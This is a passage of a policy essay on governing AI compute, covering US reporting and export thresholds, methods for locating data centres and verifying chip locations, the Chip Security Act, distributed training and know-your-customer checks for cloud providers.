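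The duty would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, as well as to citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States. Commerce said its definition of a company could include academic institutions. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This estimate was plausible in September 2024, when the largest single site in Epoch AI's data had about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

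The proposal covers clusters, but most of it is about models. It lists four topics that the bureau's questions had to address: training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, safety tests, and other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. None is specifically about where a cluster is or who its customers are. The bureau could have added such questions, and the order required owners to report locations. But a compute provider that only rented out its chips would have had little to report on the four topics.

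This is partly because Commerce was acting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries on which national defence depends. It wanted to know how many American companies had advanced models, or the hardware to develop them, and whether the defence industry could rely on those models. Knowing who rented the machines mattered less for that purpose.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had turned its proposal into a final rule. Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed that governments can administer reporting based on compute, although nobody tested whether companies would report accurately if they had reason not to. The claim that the order showed governments can administer such reporting seems overstated for clusters, because Commerce chose companies for its survey based on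 whether they were developing models, and the quarterly reports never began.

### From 101,000 chips to 758

Two later American rules used TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a set of export controls on advanced chips, had a threshold of 253 million TPP for certain shipments to friendly countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes to clients, exporters of larger shipments had to send the government the buyer's written commitments before shipping the chips. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

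The regulation that rescinded it introduced a threshold of 12 million TPP. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than this amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the threshold to about 750 H100s, close to the 758 in the table.

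| Threshold | What counts towards it | H100s | Power for servers | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second (2023 order and 2024 proposal) | All the chips in one fast network | 101,000 | 129 MW | 2.9 days |
| 253 million TPP (January 2025) | The chips in a shipment | 16,000 | 20 MW | 18 days |
| 12 million TPP (November 2026) | Computing provided to companies from certain countries | 758 | 1 MW | 386 days |

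The table assumes 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed and uses the server figure from Sastry and colleagues for power. The 2025 and 2026 rules were not designed to measure training runs, so the last column shows only what someone could do with that many chips.

The 2023 threshold makes sense if the government wanted reports from only a few leading developers. A cluster at that threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and the order also required reports on models trained at that size. The order would have been harder to defend if it had required hundreds of ordinary businesses to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

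In 2026, the government instead wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. It already barred many sales of these chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". If the threshold had been 101,000 chips, a Chinese company could have rented 100,000 from an overseas data centre without triggering the rule. The much lower threshold also places relatively little burden on other customers, because their chips do not count towards it. A data centre with a million chips can stay below 12 million TPP if it rents only 700 H100s to the companies concerned.

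The American licensing rule starts at a lower level than the reporting rule, even though a licence is a heavier burden than a report. This is because the licensing rule singles out customers by nationality. An authority that wanted to treat all customers alike could not adopt the same figure of 758 chips, because it would have to ask many more companies about their work, most of which would be of no interest to it.

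The three main American texts also treat multiple sites differently. The 2023 order counted each data centre separately, which was easy to apply but allowed an owner to build two clusters of 60,000 H100s in different towns and report neither. The 2024 proposal would have counted them together if the link between them was fast enough. Under the 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That could describe many ordinary cloud businesses, which copy data between sites so that a power cut at one does not stop the service. A broad definition makes it harder to avoid a rule by splitting up a cluster, but an operator may have to examine its whole network to find out whether the rule applies.

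### When developers need less computing

All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that more computing makes more dangerous AI possible, but better algorithms weaken this connection. Suppose developers needed half as much compute each year to build a model with the same abilities. A model that took a month to train on 101,000 H100s in 2023 would then take a month on about 12,600 in 2026, and an authority still using the 2023 threshold would no longer detect it.

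Developers can also build on earlier work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to develop a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or let the finished model do more computing each time it answers. Ansari suggests that with the last method, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a reduction of that size would matter to an authority because a cluster of 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and only 39 days to perform 10^24.

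The 2023 order addressed part of the problem by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one. It made no similar exception for clusters. A laboratory with 758 H100s could train such a model in about four days, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds are only a first filter. The authority uses compute to decide whom to question, then judges the danger from tests and other evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari accepts thresholds on these terms, as useful for identifying potentially powerful models but insufficient on their own. This is a good answer to the complaint that many large clusters do harmless work, since the authority can ask their owners a few questions and then leave them alone. It does not help with dangerous projects below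 the threshold, because the authority would not examine them.

Another reply is to revise the threshold regularly. Commerce had instructions to do this, and Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold for models to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. But efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, and most proposals would raise it. Commerce, too, suggested in 2024 that updates might limit the number of additional companies affected, with good reason, because clusters were growing quickly. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times as many H100-equivalents as the 2023 threshold. The average site that Epoch AI tracked had about 159 megawatts for computing hardware, more than enough to power the roughly 101,000 H100s that would reach that threshold. A few giant sites raise that average, but the old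 threshold would clearly cover many more companies than the zero to 15 estimated in 2024.

An authority therefore has to decide what it wants to track. To track the few most advanced projects, it can raise the compute threshold as the largest clusters grow. To track everyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve, until the rule covers so many small clusters that it becomes unworkable. A compute threshold can serve the first aim for as long as the leading developers keep using more computing than everyone else, but it is mainly a temporary measure for the second.

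### Including inference

The growing role of inference is a more serious objection to rules about models than to rules about data centres. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari writes that the threshold regimes he compares, including the AI Act and the 2023 order, base their duties on training compute and do not mention inference. That is true of the order's threshold for models, but his comparison omits the order's rule for clusters. That rule depended on what the machines could do, so it could have covered a site that had never trained a model. The words "for training AI" leave some doubt, because they may only specify how to calculate a cluster's computing speed, or they may restrict the duty to clusters intended for training. A new rule could remove the doubt by applying to computing capacity regardless of use, as Baker and colleagues do when they include mass deployment in their scope.

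A large inference cluster can do a great deal of work without training a new model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of an advanced model needs a few dozen chips. At that rate, 101,000 H100s could run a few thousand copies at once. A company could, for example, have all of them look for weaknesses in other people's software.

Copies of a model can run without fast connections to each other, however. A company could put 5,000 chips in each of 20 cities, with ordinary internet links between them, and offer much the same service as it could from one building. None of these sites would have met the 2023 definition, and the 2024 proposal would not have counted them together. To cover inference properly, an authority would need to add up the chips that one company owns or rents, wherever they are. Operators would have to share information about their customers, or the authority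 would have to collect it from each operator. Even then, the authority would miss models small enough to run on a few machines in an office.

### The costs of drawing the line too low or too high

If the threshold is too low, organisations with nothing to do with advanced AI have to file reports. A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about one megawatt for its servers, and a well-funded university or a large bank could plausibly have one. As chips improve, fewer will provide the same capacity. The US Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Technology companies with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a university department might have to take the time from its research staff. If 500 organisations had the same duties,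 the total would be about 167,000 hours a year, and officials would have to read hundreds of reports to find the few that mattered.

If the threshold is too high, the authority misses projects it would want to know about. A developer with 50,000 H100s, half the number in the 2023 threshold, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in six days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Under the order, the developer would have had to report the larger model but not the cluster, so the authority would have had only the developer's own account of the training.

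Whether it is worse to cover too many data centres or too few depends on what the rule requires. An unnecessary registration takes an afternoon, while an unnecessary licence can delay a research project for months. A register can therefore have a fairly low threshold, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month and far more than most university departments would use. Owners could report each site's location, capacity and operator once and update the entry when these changed. The authority could ask detailed questions about customers and workloads only for the largest sites, or for smaller ones where it had a specific reason.

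## Finding data centres and counting their chips

An authority that wants a register of every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents can start by ordering the owners to sign up. Most large companies would probably do so, because their sites are already public knowledge. The authority needs information from other sources to find owners who don't register and to check the figures of those who do. Chip sellers, customs offices and electricity companies have some of this information, and satellite images, the chips themselves and people who work at a site can provide more.

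### Registers of operators

A register of data centres gives the authority a name, an address and someone who must answer its questions. Malaysia is planning one, under pressure to show that companies do not use the country to get around American export controls. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they bring into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that operators would also have to declare their electricity consumption, and that the Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

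Johari later said that the duty would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls. That is enough if the aim is to stop restricted chips from leaving for China, but it would not show how much AI computing Malaysia has. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that he also has not specified whether operators must declare models and serial numbers, or whether officials will visit. Officials cannot work out computing capacity from a chip count without knowing the models. Without serial numbers, an inspector could count 5,000 chips in a hall and still not know whether they were the 5,000 that the operator imported.

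The authority also has to choose who registers, since the builder of a site and the owner of its chips may be different companies, as at Abilene. Many data centres rent out space and power for other companies' machines (colocation), and the landlord may have no record of how many chips its tenants have installed. It would make sense for the owner of the chips to declare them and for the landlord to declare its tenants and how much power each has reserved. The authority could then compare declarations from two companies with different interests.

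Even so, a register contains only what companies choose to tell the authority, like the notices that model providers send under the AI Act. Fines for false entries will not deter companies unless the authority can detect them.

### Sales and customs records

Chipmakers and server makers keep records of who bought their products, and customs offices keep records of what crossed the border. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, recommend starting with these records and following the chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that only a few companies make the chips, that secret sites may be hard to detect, and that developers will increasingly be able to use several data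 centres as one. Under their scheme, the authority uses declarations, inspections or monitoring of the factories to establish where the chips are on a starting date. Cameras or signals from the chips then show whether any have moved.

Ordinary trade records were not designed to track chips and tend not to show where a chip goes after its first sale. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. In November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

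Outsiders can also trace some chips through trade data. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. It examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one company, Megaspeed of Singapore. At the prices assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), an H100 with its share of a server costs about $41,000, so $4.6 billion would buy roughly 112,000 of them.

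An authority can use a record of purchases on that scale to decide whom to visit, but not to establish where the chips are now. American and Singaporean officials have investigated Megaspeed for more than a year over suspicions that it diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Nvidia has counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed. The authorities could settle the question by counting the chips themselves and comparing serial numbers with the sales records.

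Small errors in these records matter a great deal. Suppose an authority knows of a million H100s in its territory and can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 may be broken, in storage or mislabelled in a spreadsheet, but together they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Sales records are therefore a good way to discover that chips are missing, but a poor way to tell whether anyone is using them to train a model.

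### Electricity

A large data centre needs a grid connection, and the company usually has to apply for it well before it installs any chips. Utilities and planning offices therefore know about many data centres before they are built. Once the site is running, the utility's meter shows how much electricity it uses. The EU already collects energy figures from data centres to promote energy efficiency.

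Estimating the number of chips from electricity use is harder. Tom's Hardware notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, that neither necessarily draws its rated power, and that processors, storage, networking and cooling use electricity too. Suppose an official knows only that a site draws an average of 50 megawatts and contains nothing but eight-H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts each. If the servers run at full power and cooling and other overheads add 50% to their consumption, the site has about 26,000 chips. If the servers average 70% of full power and the overheads add only 20%, it has about 47,000.

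Meter readings are more useful for checking a declaration. If an operator has declared 20,000 H100s, which need about 25 megawatts when they are busy, but uses only 2 megawatts, it should have to explain the difference. The chips may still be in boxes, since months can pass between import and installation, or they may no longer be in the country. Johari has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. An electricity record could have raised suspicion in such a case, although someone would still have had to inspect the site to confirm it.

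Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. The main purpose is to stop companies from holding capacity they will not need for years, but the charge should also bring the figures in connection agreements closer to the sites' actual use. The utility's meters do not record electricity that a site generates for itself. Meter readings also do not distinguish AI from other computing, so the utility's list of large customers will include many that are of no interest to the authority.

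### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images show buildings whether or not their owners have declared them. Commercial companies sell images good enough to follow construction, and intelligence agencies have better ones. Thermal images can indicate whether a site is giving off heat, and so whether its machines are running.

To estimate how much computing a building contains, an analyst first estimates its power capacity. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside the halls indicates how much power the machines inside can draw. Building and generator permits help check that estimate. To convert megawatts into a number of chips, the analyst then needs to know which chips the owner has bought. An image of the roof does not show this, but company announcements often do.

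Epoch AI, which works in this way, estimates that Stargate Abilene has 824 megawatts for computing hardware and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Its usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 either way, so the true power is probably between 589 and 1,154 megawatts. If Epoch has the mix of chips right, that corresponds to about 728,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chips would add to the error. 824 megawatts would power at most 646,000 actual H100s, by the server figure above, and would provide only about 393,000 H100-equivalents if the site had as much computing power per megawatt as Huawei's at Horinger.

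Even the lowest of these figures is far above 10,000, so an error of this size does not affect whether Abilene belongs on the register. But it does make a declaration much harder for the authority to check. If Oracle left 100,000 H100-equivalents out of its entry, the omission would be only a tenth of the total, well within the margin of error.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could keep a very large site secret. Rahman, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that data centres on the scale of the most advanced projects are too big and use too much power to hide. Scher and Thiergart, who consider the case of a government trying to hide data centres, expect covert sites to be difficult to detect.

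Epoch AI has mostly tracked companies that announce their sites, apply for permits and want investors to know about them, so its success does not show whether a government could hide a site. A government that controlled its own planning offices and electricity company could withhold two of the three kinds of evidence that Epoch AI uses, leaving only satellite images. Even so, it seems unlikely that a state could hide a site like Colossus 2 from a determined rival for long. Such a site needs about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a foreign intelligence agency would have years of construction in which to notice where the power was going. A site with 10,000 chips would be easier to hide because it needs about a hundredth of the power. The public record is incomplete even for sites that nobody is hiding, since more than half of the world's AI compute was outside the sites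 that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can help to establish its own location. The usual proposal relies on "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

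**maximum distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2**

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The true distance is usually well below the limit, since signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre and cables seldom run in a straight line.

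A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres, which includes both Malaysia and much of China. The chip may have moved, or the network may have been busy. The method can only rule places out, but the landmark can narrow the area by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, and other landmarks can narrow it further.

The landmark also has to identify the chip that is responding. Recent AI chips can identify themselves by signing a message with a secret cryptographic key they contain, a procedure called attestation. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Satellite navigation cannot replace landmarks, because GPS signals are easier to fake and often do not get through the walls of a data centre, according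 to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

The method is cheap. IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But an authority would learn little from it about what happens at the site. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The reply also does not show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, the result would be the same, because the chips would still be where they should be.

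Delay checks also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, since those chips are not connected to anything. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. The institute's researchers consider video cheaper than a physical inspection but easier to fake. If thousands of chips stopped responding at once, that would be a reason to visit, provided the authority had a list of the chips that should respond.

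Critics have compared location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption chip that officials could unlock. The comparison is weak for a simple delay check, which does not expose a customer's data. It is stronger if the same channel could later carry instructions to the chip, so it matters who writes the software and whether customers can inspect it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

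Nvidia introduced a product with some of these abilities in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data on the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. NVIDIA (2026) published the program's source code so that others could audit it. The service also keeps an inventory of chips and uses attestation to check that nobody has altered their built-in software. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can show where each chip is running but cannot switch one off. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

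Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence harder to decline. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia said that it would also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

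Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, a small number compared with the size of a single site such as Colossus 2. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked this figure and that Nvidia gave neither a starting date for the requirement nor a total of installed chips to compare it with. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply, though a company that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery might comply without one.

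The arrangement leaves the data with the operator and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. American officials can ask for the data in an audit, but the announcement includes no similar access for other governments. A Malaysian or European authority that wanted it would have to require operators by law to provide it.

### The Chip Security Act

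The US Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

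The bill does not prescribe the method. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee lists regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and delay-based checks among the acceptable mechanisms. An official could learn far more from a delay check, which produces evidence that the operator has not written, than from a yearly certificate, which is another declaration by an interested party. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

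The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The industry's objection has become harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires customers to use its own tracking software, although nobody has shown publicly that a determined operator could not deceive the software.

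The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March 2026. According to anonymous sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the annual defence bill, the last of the congressional leaders to do so. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

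Both the Act and Nvidia's requirement cover chips outside the United States. They would help an authority find chips moved from Malaysia to China, but would provide no new information about the largest American sites, such as Colossus 2 and Abilene.

### Whistleblowers

People who work at a site, or sell to it, can report things that instruments cannot detect. An engineer may know that a hall has twice as many chips as the company declared, and an accountant may know that an order was for someone other than the named buyer. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rules, partly because governments have long experience with them.

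The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would set up a reward scheme at the Bureau of Industry and Security for people who report illegal chip exports. Someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers to punish staff who report lawfully, and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

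Such a scheme only works if somebody can be fined for a violation. It fits illegal exports well, but would do little for an employee who reported an undeclared cluster in a country without a register. It also requires that people can speak safely, and an employee of a secret government project may face prison for doing so. Nor can an authority rely on whistleblowers, because it cannot tell whether silence means there is nothing to report.

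### Spreading training over smaller sites

All the methods for finding data centres work best on large ones. The main objection to basing oversight on large sites is that developers may not always need them. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could train a model above the existing legal thresholds on hardware spread over many sites, each too small to appear on any register yet proposed. If he is right, an authority could know every large data centre in its territory and still miss a training run it was supposed to supervise.

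The evidence for this technique is partly extrapolated. The simulation draws on experiments with much smaller models, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the AI Act's threshold. Rahman acknowledges that the precise results become very uncertain at the largest scales and that some of his assumptions favour the developer, such as ample training data and up to two years to finish. He still considers the basic finding robust, and research in this area is advancing so quickly that an authority would be unwise to assume the technique will fail.

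Developers may be able to hide training by spreading it across many sites, but they have little reason to do so now. It costs more, wastes computing power and makes maintenance harder, and Rahman describes the extra cost as unattractive at present. No current rule would make it worthwhile for a large commercial developer, which can train in one place and only has to file some paperwork. The simulation assumes an international agreement that bans large training runs, which would give some developers a much stronger reason to hide. Looking for large buildings therefore becomes a less reliable way to find training as governments restrict it more.

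Rahman goes through possible countermeasures and rates them by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. He rejects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic. The measures he recommends include these four:

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
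| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration threshold based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ratings are his judgement, not the result of trials, but his reasoning is fairly persuasive. A chip register does not depend on the size of a building, and a developer who spreads out the work needs more chips in total, so more would be missing from the records. Such a project also needs more people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could reveal it. The register still has a gap, because many chips already in use cannot report their location and will remain useful for years.

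AI data centres are expensive, so forensic accounting could help find undeclared ones. Rahman compares this to looking for money laundering in patterns of payments. An auditor could compare a company's spending on chips, premises and electricity with what it has declared, and investigate any discrepancy. This should work well for a company in a market economy, which has banks, suppliers and tax returns, but much less well for a government whose payments stay within the state. For states, Rahman would add conventional intelligence work and short-notice inspections like those the United States and Russia have carried out at each other's nuclear sites.

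Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). The memory threshold would close a gap in the American order of 2023 and later proposals, which defined a cluster by speed alone even though memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can hold. It would not prevent an illicit training run of 10^25 FLOP, but he estimates that it would raise the cost by about half.

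The figure of 16 comes from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement, and it is hard to reconcile with a register that starts at 10,000. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers. Rahman says the burden would be low because ordinary workstations and single servers fall below the threshold, but a university laboratory with three servers would exceed it, as would a great many companies that are under no suspicion. Governments might accept this burden under an international ban on large training runs, but it would be far too much paperwork for an authority that only wants to know who is running the largest projects. Such an authority could keep the higher threshold for sites and require chip sellers to report each sale and resale. The duty would then fall mostly on businesses that already keep the records, and a laboratory with three servers would be recorded without having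 to file a report.

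## Knowing who is using the computing power

Even an accurate register would show an authority that a European cloud firm owns, for example, 2,000 H100s, but not who rents them. The firm knows who its customers are, or can find out, because it signs the contracts and sends the bills. Most proposals for overseeing customers therefore have the cloud firm make the first check, as banks do before they open an account.

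An operator can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation without opening the customer's files or knowing anything about its model. The operator's systems record which account used which chips and for how long, while the customer loads its own software and data, often encrypted. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the operator records 720,000 chip-hours whether the customer trained a language model, ran copies of an existing one or simulated the weather. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in that time, or twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Either way, the customer can't have completed a training run of 10^25 FLOP on those machines, and the operator can tell an authority so.

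### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, with four roles. A provider would secure its data centres and protect its customers' models from theft. It would keep records of who used large amounts of computing, so that officials could see them when necessary. It would verify that customers were doing what they had declared or what the law allowed, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending service to customers who broke them.

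Providers already do much of the securing and record-keeping because they have to keep intruders out and charge customers for what they use. They have less commercial reason to verify and enforce. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 800 H100s pays about $14 million a year, which the provider loses if it discovers something wrong with the customer. The provider therefore has a reason not to look very hard, unless the penalty for missing a problem is larger than the lost income.

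In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers, revise it as the technology changed, and tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a government can hardly take back a chip it has allowed a company to buy, while a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut off access at any time.

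In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a duty of this kind, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on President Trump's January 2021 order aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, and partly on President Biden's 2023 AI order. Commerce never turned the proposal into a final rule.

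### What a check involves

Suppose the European firm with 2,000 H100s receives an order for 800 of them from a company registered in Dublin. Together, the 2024 proposal and the American rule of November 2026 contain most of the steps of a reasonable check.

The firm first checks the customer's identity. It compares the customer's documents with the public company register, confirms that the person signing the contract is authorised to do so, and notes where the payments come from. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would also have collected email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. These checks catch invented companies but not real ones acting for somebody else.

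The firm therefore asks who owns the customer. The Dublin company may belong to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as a person who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Under the 2026 rule, the test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and operators are also expected to screen for direct or indirect control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), one of many law firms' notes on the rule, takes this to mean that operators cannot check only the list of shareholders.

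The operator then adds up the computing that the customer and its sister companies rent at all of the operator's sites, because four orders for 200 chips provide as much computing as one for 800. It also asks for a written statement of what the computing is for and whether the customer will resell it or train models for anyone else. The operator can't easily confirm the answers, but if they prove false, it has grounds to end the contract, and an investigator has evidence that the customer lied.

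The firm then keeps the documents, the answers and the usage figures. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have kept such records for two years after an account closed. Without these records, an official who learned in March of a dangerous model could not find out who had rented the chips the previous summer.

A customer may also pass the first check and raise doubts later. Warning signs include a new company with no staff that wants thousands of chips, payments from an unrelated business, or logins from a country the customer never mentioned. None of these proves wrongdoing, and start-ups often have few staff and place large orders. The operator should ask for an explanation and record it.

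The two American texts differ on the last step, reporting to the government. The 2024 proposal would have made providers report certain training runs within 15 days of learning about them. The 2026 rule does not require operators to make comparable routine reports about their customers. Most of the information stays in the companies' files until an official asks for it or somebody applies for a licence.

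### The American rule of November 2026

Before the new rule, Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced American chips abroad even though they could not lawfully buy them. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

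BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that access to large amounts of computing, whether for training models or running them, could help hostile states develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, the companies covered with more than the 12 million TPP discussed earlier. That is 758 H100s or, by the National Law Review's calculation, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Data centres that are linked physically or digitally count together.

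A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, so subsidiaries of such companies count wherever they are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Computing used by a customer from an unrestricted country can also count if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. On a literal reading, a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s and licenses its model to a Chinese carmaker could bring its host under the rule. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious operator would have to ask its customers who their own customers are.

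Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control any of them. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will need BIS's permission (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

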